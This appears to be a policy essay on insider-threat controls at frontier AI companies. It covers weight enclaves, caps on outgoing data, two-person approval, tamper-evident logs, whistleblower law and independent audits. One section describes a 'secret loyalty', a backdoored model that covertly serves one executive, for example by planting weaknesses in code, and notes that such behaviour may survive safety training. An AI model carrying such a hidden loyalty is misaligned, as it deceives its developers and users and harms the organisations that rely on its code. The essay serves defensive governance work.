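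Federal whistleblower protection depends on what the employee reports. Securities law protects employees who report fraud against investors, which could include false statements about safety by a company that sells shares to the public. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets someone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. These laws offer little protection to a researcher who reports something dangerous but legal.

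In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to fill this gap. As introduced, the bill covers contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security even if the company has broken no law. It also protects warnings about security weaknesses that could let someone steal an AI system. A person in the position Aschenbrenner describes could have relied on that provision if it had been law.

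None of these laws stops an employer from monitoring the people they protect. A company can lawfully log that an evaluator opened 40 pages of test results. If someone uses that log to punish her, she may have to prove it in court much later. The chance of winning a lawsuit in two years offers little reassurance to someone whose visa depends on the job.

### The harm from doing too little

Spies and thieves also damage trust. After someone finds a recorder in a conference room, everyone who used the room wonders what they said there. If the suspect is Saudi, colleagues may avoid other Saudi and Muslim employees, who have done nothing wrong. Employees at a company with no monitoring still suspect each other, but their suspicions come from gossip, which is especially unfair to people with foreign names.

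When drives disappeared from a vault at Los Alamos in 2000, investigators could not narrow the search to a few people because the vault did not require staff to sign the drives out. They questioned and polygraphed many people, nearly all of whom a sign-out sheet would have spared. The drives turned up behind a copying machine, and the government never established who had put them there.

Stricter rules on investigators might have helped Wen Ho Lee. Officials leaked details about him to reporters before prosecutors had charged him. In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid him about $1.6 million to settle a privacy lawsuit. A company can't control every rumor, but it can discipline anyone who names a colleague under review, and tell the colleague in writing when the review has cleared them.

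Clear rules on sharing would help safety researchers as well. A company could publish a list of the outside groups its evaluators may talk to and the kinds of test results they may share without asking. An evaluator who followed the list could point to it if a manager later called the conversation a leak, and one who sent model code to a friend couldn't plausibly claim to have misunderstood the rules. The company would have to keep the list broad enough for outside testers to do useful work, or it would become a way to forbid criticism.

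Records can clear innocent people only while the company uses them for the purpose it announced. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) reviews cases in which employers monitored staff or collected sensitive information beyond the stated purpose, or in ways that put employees' privacy at serious risk, and argues for monitoring focused on actual insider threats. An engineer may welcome a log that proves he never opened a stolen file, but he will like it less if his manager also uses it in his annual review to ask why he started work at eleven.

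## Limiting what one person can do, and checking those who watch

A company that limits what any one person can do has less need to guess who is dangerous. If nobody acting alone can copy model weights, a recruited spy faces the same obstacle as an angry engineer or a hacker with a stolen password, and the company doesn't have to ask staff about their relatives. But these limits slow work down, and a company's own program is least able to check the people who run them and the executives those people report to.

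### Fewer people, narrower permissions

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

Better software can reduce the conflict. A researcher who wants to know how a model answers 10,000 questions can run the test through a restricted interface that returns the answers without offering any way to copy the file of weights. RAND notes that most work with weights doesn't require free access to all of them, so hundreds of people could use a model while only a few could read the file itself.

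The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further. It would keep the weights in "weight enclaves," isolated networks that run only code the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody could log in and type commands. This would stop an engineer from improvising a way to copy the weights, but it would also prevent fixing a failed training run by trial and error, because each attempt would first need to be tested and signed. The draft allows freer experiments outside the enclaves, on systems that don't hold the protected weights.

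### Capping what can leave

A leading model's weights are terabytes in size and a written answer is very small, so a company can cap how much data leaves an enclave each second. The draft calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if every alarm fails.

The table assumes a two-terabyte model, and answers that leave at 200 bytes a second for each user, or roughly 50 tokens (word fragments).

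| Cap on outgoing data | Users it can serve at once | Time to move the weights at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes a second | 500 | 231 days |
| 10 megabytes a second | 50,000 | 2.3 days |
| 200 megabytes a second | 1 million | 2.8 hours |

At the lowest cap, a thief would have to block all legitimate traffic for most of a year. At the highest, a thief who used only 1% of the capacity could finish in 12 days, and the extra traffic might be hard to notice. RAND reports that its experts debated such caps heatedly, with some calling them incredibly useful and others calling them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right about different systems, since a cap suits a model that only the company's researchers use much better than one that serves the public.

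Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest reducing the traffic, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before an answer crosses the boundary. Someone would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted disks, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The cap also wouldn't stop someone from stealing a training method that fits on one page.

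### The two-person rule

The draft requires two authorized people for the most sensitive operations on weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian at the highest of its five Sensitivity Levels. The company could enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works alone. Two authorized people must also be present whenever anyone is in the rooms that house the protected systems.

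The chance that both people are harmful is:

P(both) = P(first is harmful) × P(second is harmful, given that the first is)

If two randomly paired people each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance that both are harmful is 1 in a million. No background check comes close to that thousandfold reduction in risk. But if a harmful person's partner has a 1 in 10 chance of going along, the chance that both take part is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

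If one of the two people is recruited, the other is more likely to be recruited too. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one custodian still needs another, and the first can tell it which colleagues are in debt or unhappy. RAND notes that recruiters don't have to reveal whom they work for and can invent a cause that appeals to the target. An engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast might believe they are helping a campaign to slow it down, and the same story could work on a colleague with the same views. Threats can also reach two people at once, as they did in the Northern Ireland bank robbery.

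Friends may approve each other's requests out of trust, without intending harm. People may also defer to rank. A junior engineer may well approve an urgent transfer at a vice president's request, especially if the vice president influences promotions.

Carelessness among approvers is probably a bigger weakness than conspiracy. If they approve half of all requests without checking them, a lone thief succeeds half the time, and the risk falls only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Guards at the Y-12 uranium site stopped responding properly to alarms that were nearly always false, and approvers who see only legitimate requests could easily stop paying attention too.

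A company can make the rule stronger by assigning partners at random. Suppose each of 30 custodians independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. A harmful custodian who is assigned a random partner has a 0.1% chance of getting another harmful one. If they can choose their partner, the chance that at least one of the other 29 is harmful is nearly 3%. The partner should also come from a different team and have a different boss. Security staff could test whether approvers are paying attention by submitting a few fake requests that deserve refusal. RAND's recommendations for its fourth security level, SL4, include staged attempts to steal model weights and occasional tests of employees' integrity.

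These controls take time and people. If custodians review 60 requests a day and spend 20 minutes on each, the reviews occupy two and a half full-time employees. Keeping two people in a room around the clock requires about ten staff working 35 hours a week, compared with five for one person. An outage at three in the morning will last longer if the second approver is asleep. The company could let one person shut a model down in an emergency but require two to copy it, since it can restart a model but can't recover a stolen copy. That would leave the company more exposed to sabotage by one person, so it would need to record each emergency shutdown and review it promptly.

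RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. A sensible company would therefore require two-person approval only for a short list of actions and automate the routine ones. Approvers would also have fewer requests to read and might read them more carefully.

### Records that one administrator cannot rewrite

Ordinary logs offer little protection against the person who maintains them. An administrator who copies the weights may also be able to delete the entry that shows it. A company can prevent this by immediately sending each entry to a second system, run by a different team, where entries can be added but not changed.

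Each entry can also carry a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so that changing one entry breaks the match with everything that follows. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company should send the latest one every day to an outsider, such as its auditor. RAND's SL4 adds hardware to protect the logs and software to check them for anything unusual.

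A log that nobody can alter can still be incomplete. Google's log may have been accurate but missed Linwei Ding's uploads because he allegedly converted the files first. Engineers have to test both whether anyone can alter a log and whether it records the actions that matter.

### The monitoring team and the executives

An insider-threat analyst can read colleagues' messages, close an alert about a friend or search for material on a critic. A company should log analysts' searches and have someone outside the team review the logs. Robert Hanssen searched the FBI's database for his name, and a routine review of searches might have raised questions about him much earlier. Opening an employee's complete file could require two people, as copying weights does.

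Someone then has to watch the reviewers, but a company can't keep adding layers of review forever. It could instead have two teams with different bosses check each other, and have an outside auditor examine a sample of both teams' work.

Executives are harder to check because they can change the rules, approve exceptions, cut the security budget or replace the head of the monitoring team. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes access granted with the cooperation of an organization's own leaders, and its SL4 calls for vetting investors and others with influence. Anthropic's safety policy also counts chief executives among the insiders to guard against. But vetting a chief executive is of limited use if the person who reads the results reports to that executive.

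### A model with a secret loyalty

Besides stealing a model, an executive could have a small team train one to serve the executive secretly while appearing to obey everyone else, which researchers call a secret loyalty. For example, a model that writes software for banks and government agencies could leave weaknesses that only the executive knows how to use. There is no public evidence that any company has done this. If one did, ordinary safety training might not remove the secret loyalty, since it did not fully remove the hidden behavior in the experiments that Martin and Mercer describe.

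An insider-threat program is badly suited to this problem. The people doing the training would have permission to use the systems, and their work would look like an approved project. If an analyst noticed something, the report would go to the executive or to someone the executive can dismiss. The program would be more likely to flag an engineer who copied the evidence for a regulator, and whistleblower law may protect that engineer only after the fact.

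A company could make it harder to train a secret loyalty into an AI model by requiring people in separate parts of the organization to approve changes to training data and instructions. Their decisions would go into records that executives can't alter. An executive could still replace anyone who refused to approve a change, so the board should hear directly about each replacement and each exception to the rules.

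Automation will weaken this defense if AI systems do the work of employees who might have objected. Thiergart and colleagues say that a main use of their standard is to protect a company close to fully automating AI research. At such a company, an executive might need very few human accomplices. The draft leaves for later versions the countermeasures aimed specifically at misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

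### What outside review has done for police departments

Police departments have a similar problem, because chiefs can ignore or weaken the systems that monitor their officers. Some cities have an inspector general who works independently of the chief. If the federal government sues a department over a pattern of rights violations, a court settlement may also require a monitor who reports to the judge.

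| Reviewer | Answers to | Access to records | If managers ignore the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court monitor | A judge | Whatever the court orders | The judge can compel the city to act |
| Los Angeles police inspector general | The civilian Police Commission | Full access under the city charter | The commission can direct the chief |
| Auditor an AI company hires | Usually the company that pays | Whatever the contract grants | The company can carry on or hire someone else |
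| AI company's board committee | The full board | Wide, but managers supply most of it | The board can dismiss the chief executive |

Outside reviewers uncovered much of what the public knows about failed police early warning systems, including how rarely Los Angeles supervisors acted on flags and how few officers Chicago enrolled in its intervention program. The departments were unlikely to publish either fact.

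Overseers who find a fault can't always get it fixed. Oakland's police had been under court supervision for more than a decade when their early warning system broke down in 2017. A judge can at least keep asking for improvements for years, while a company can usually end an auditor's contract. Boards have more formal power than auditors, but they can also lose a confrontation with a popular leader, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman in 2023.

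Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose ways to make audits more independent. Auditors would disclose financial ties to the companies and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. The audits would cover protection against model theft and how the company makes safety decisions. Auditors could read governance records and interview staff. In an interview, an engineer under pressure from an executive could tell an auditor things that logs don't record.

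The proposal grades audits on four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second, which relies less on what the company tells the auditor, is a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit today could therefore catch a careless executive more easily than one who set out to deceive the auditor. Several of the coauthors work for organizations that assess AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits, but admitting that the strongest audits don't yet exist goes against that interest.

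### What the September 2026 accord requires

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies developing the most advanced models should have:

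- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure their models don't hack other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
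- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Executive Order, Industry Accord*).

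The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it acknowledges that laws might eventually include its measures. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start." *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies already followed several of the practices. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). A government board with access to company records would be closer to a police inspector general than anything in the four layers.

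All four layers concern how models behave. As reported, they don't cover vetting staff, limiting who can copy weights, or checking how a company monitors its employees. The accord also doesn't address problems like the recorder OpenAI found in its conference room the day after the signing.

The accord could help more with secret loyalties, since a model that secretly serves one executive is not behaving as the company claims. An outside auditor could look for such behavior, and internal teams could bypass the chief executive by reporting directly to a board committee. Whether this works depends heavily on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see. A company that takes the accord seriously could also ask the auditor and committee to review its insider-threat program.

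### Safeguards for the people under watch

A monitoring program needs limits of its own. Each of those below responds to something that went wrong elsewhere.

| Safeguard | What the company does | Failure it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose | Tells staff what the monitoring is for, and gets approval from outside the monitoring team for any new use | While looking for leaked secrets, the FDA captured scientists' messages to Congress and lawyers |
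| Limited data | Collects only what serves that purpose, and deletes it on a schedule | H&M managers kept notes on employees' illnesses and family problems |
| Human review | Has someone who understands the job review each flag, and rechecks a sample of decisions | San Francisco sergeants threw out nearly a third of alerts without making the rest more accurate |
| Notice and appeal | Tells the person what the concern is, and lets someone outside their chain of command hear an appeal | William Greene lost his job over statements from informants he could not question |
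| Separation from discipline | Keeps flags out of pay, promotion and performance reviews | Chicago officials questioned officers on a prediction list in ways the union considered adversarial |
| Published error counts | Reports how many people it flagged, cleared and restricted | Chicago's prediction reports went missing, so nobody can check how accurate they were |

Some of these safeguards need exceptions. The company may have to delay notice while a theft could be under way, but it should set a deadline for telling the person. Separating monitoring from discipline should mean that a flag starts an inquiry but proves nothing, and that people outside the monitoring team decide on any punishment using evidence the employee can answer. It can't protect an employee from punishment after an investigation has shown that they stole.

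Deleting data conflicts with keeping records that could clear someone. When analysts close a case, the company could delete the messages and personal details they collected but keep basic access logs for several years. Anyone cleared should be able to ask for a copy of the decision, in case the same suspicion comes up again under a new manager.

Error counts are the safeguard a company is most likely to resist, because the numbers will look bad. The hypothetical company of 5,000 might have to report that it flagged 254 people in a year, suspended nine, reversed three suspensions on appeal and confirmed one theft. Staff might be alarmed to see how many flags uncovered nothing, but they could also see that most flagged people kept their access. Publishing such a small number of suspensions could identify individuals, so the company might publish ranges and give the exact numbers to its auditor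 and board committee.

These counts leave out the thieves the system missed. To estimate how many it misses, the company could ask volunteers to pose as insider threats, as Google did. If the system found six of 20, the company could report a recall of 30% and warn that, with so few volunteers, the true figure for that kind of theft could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.
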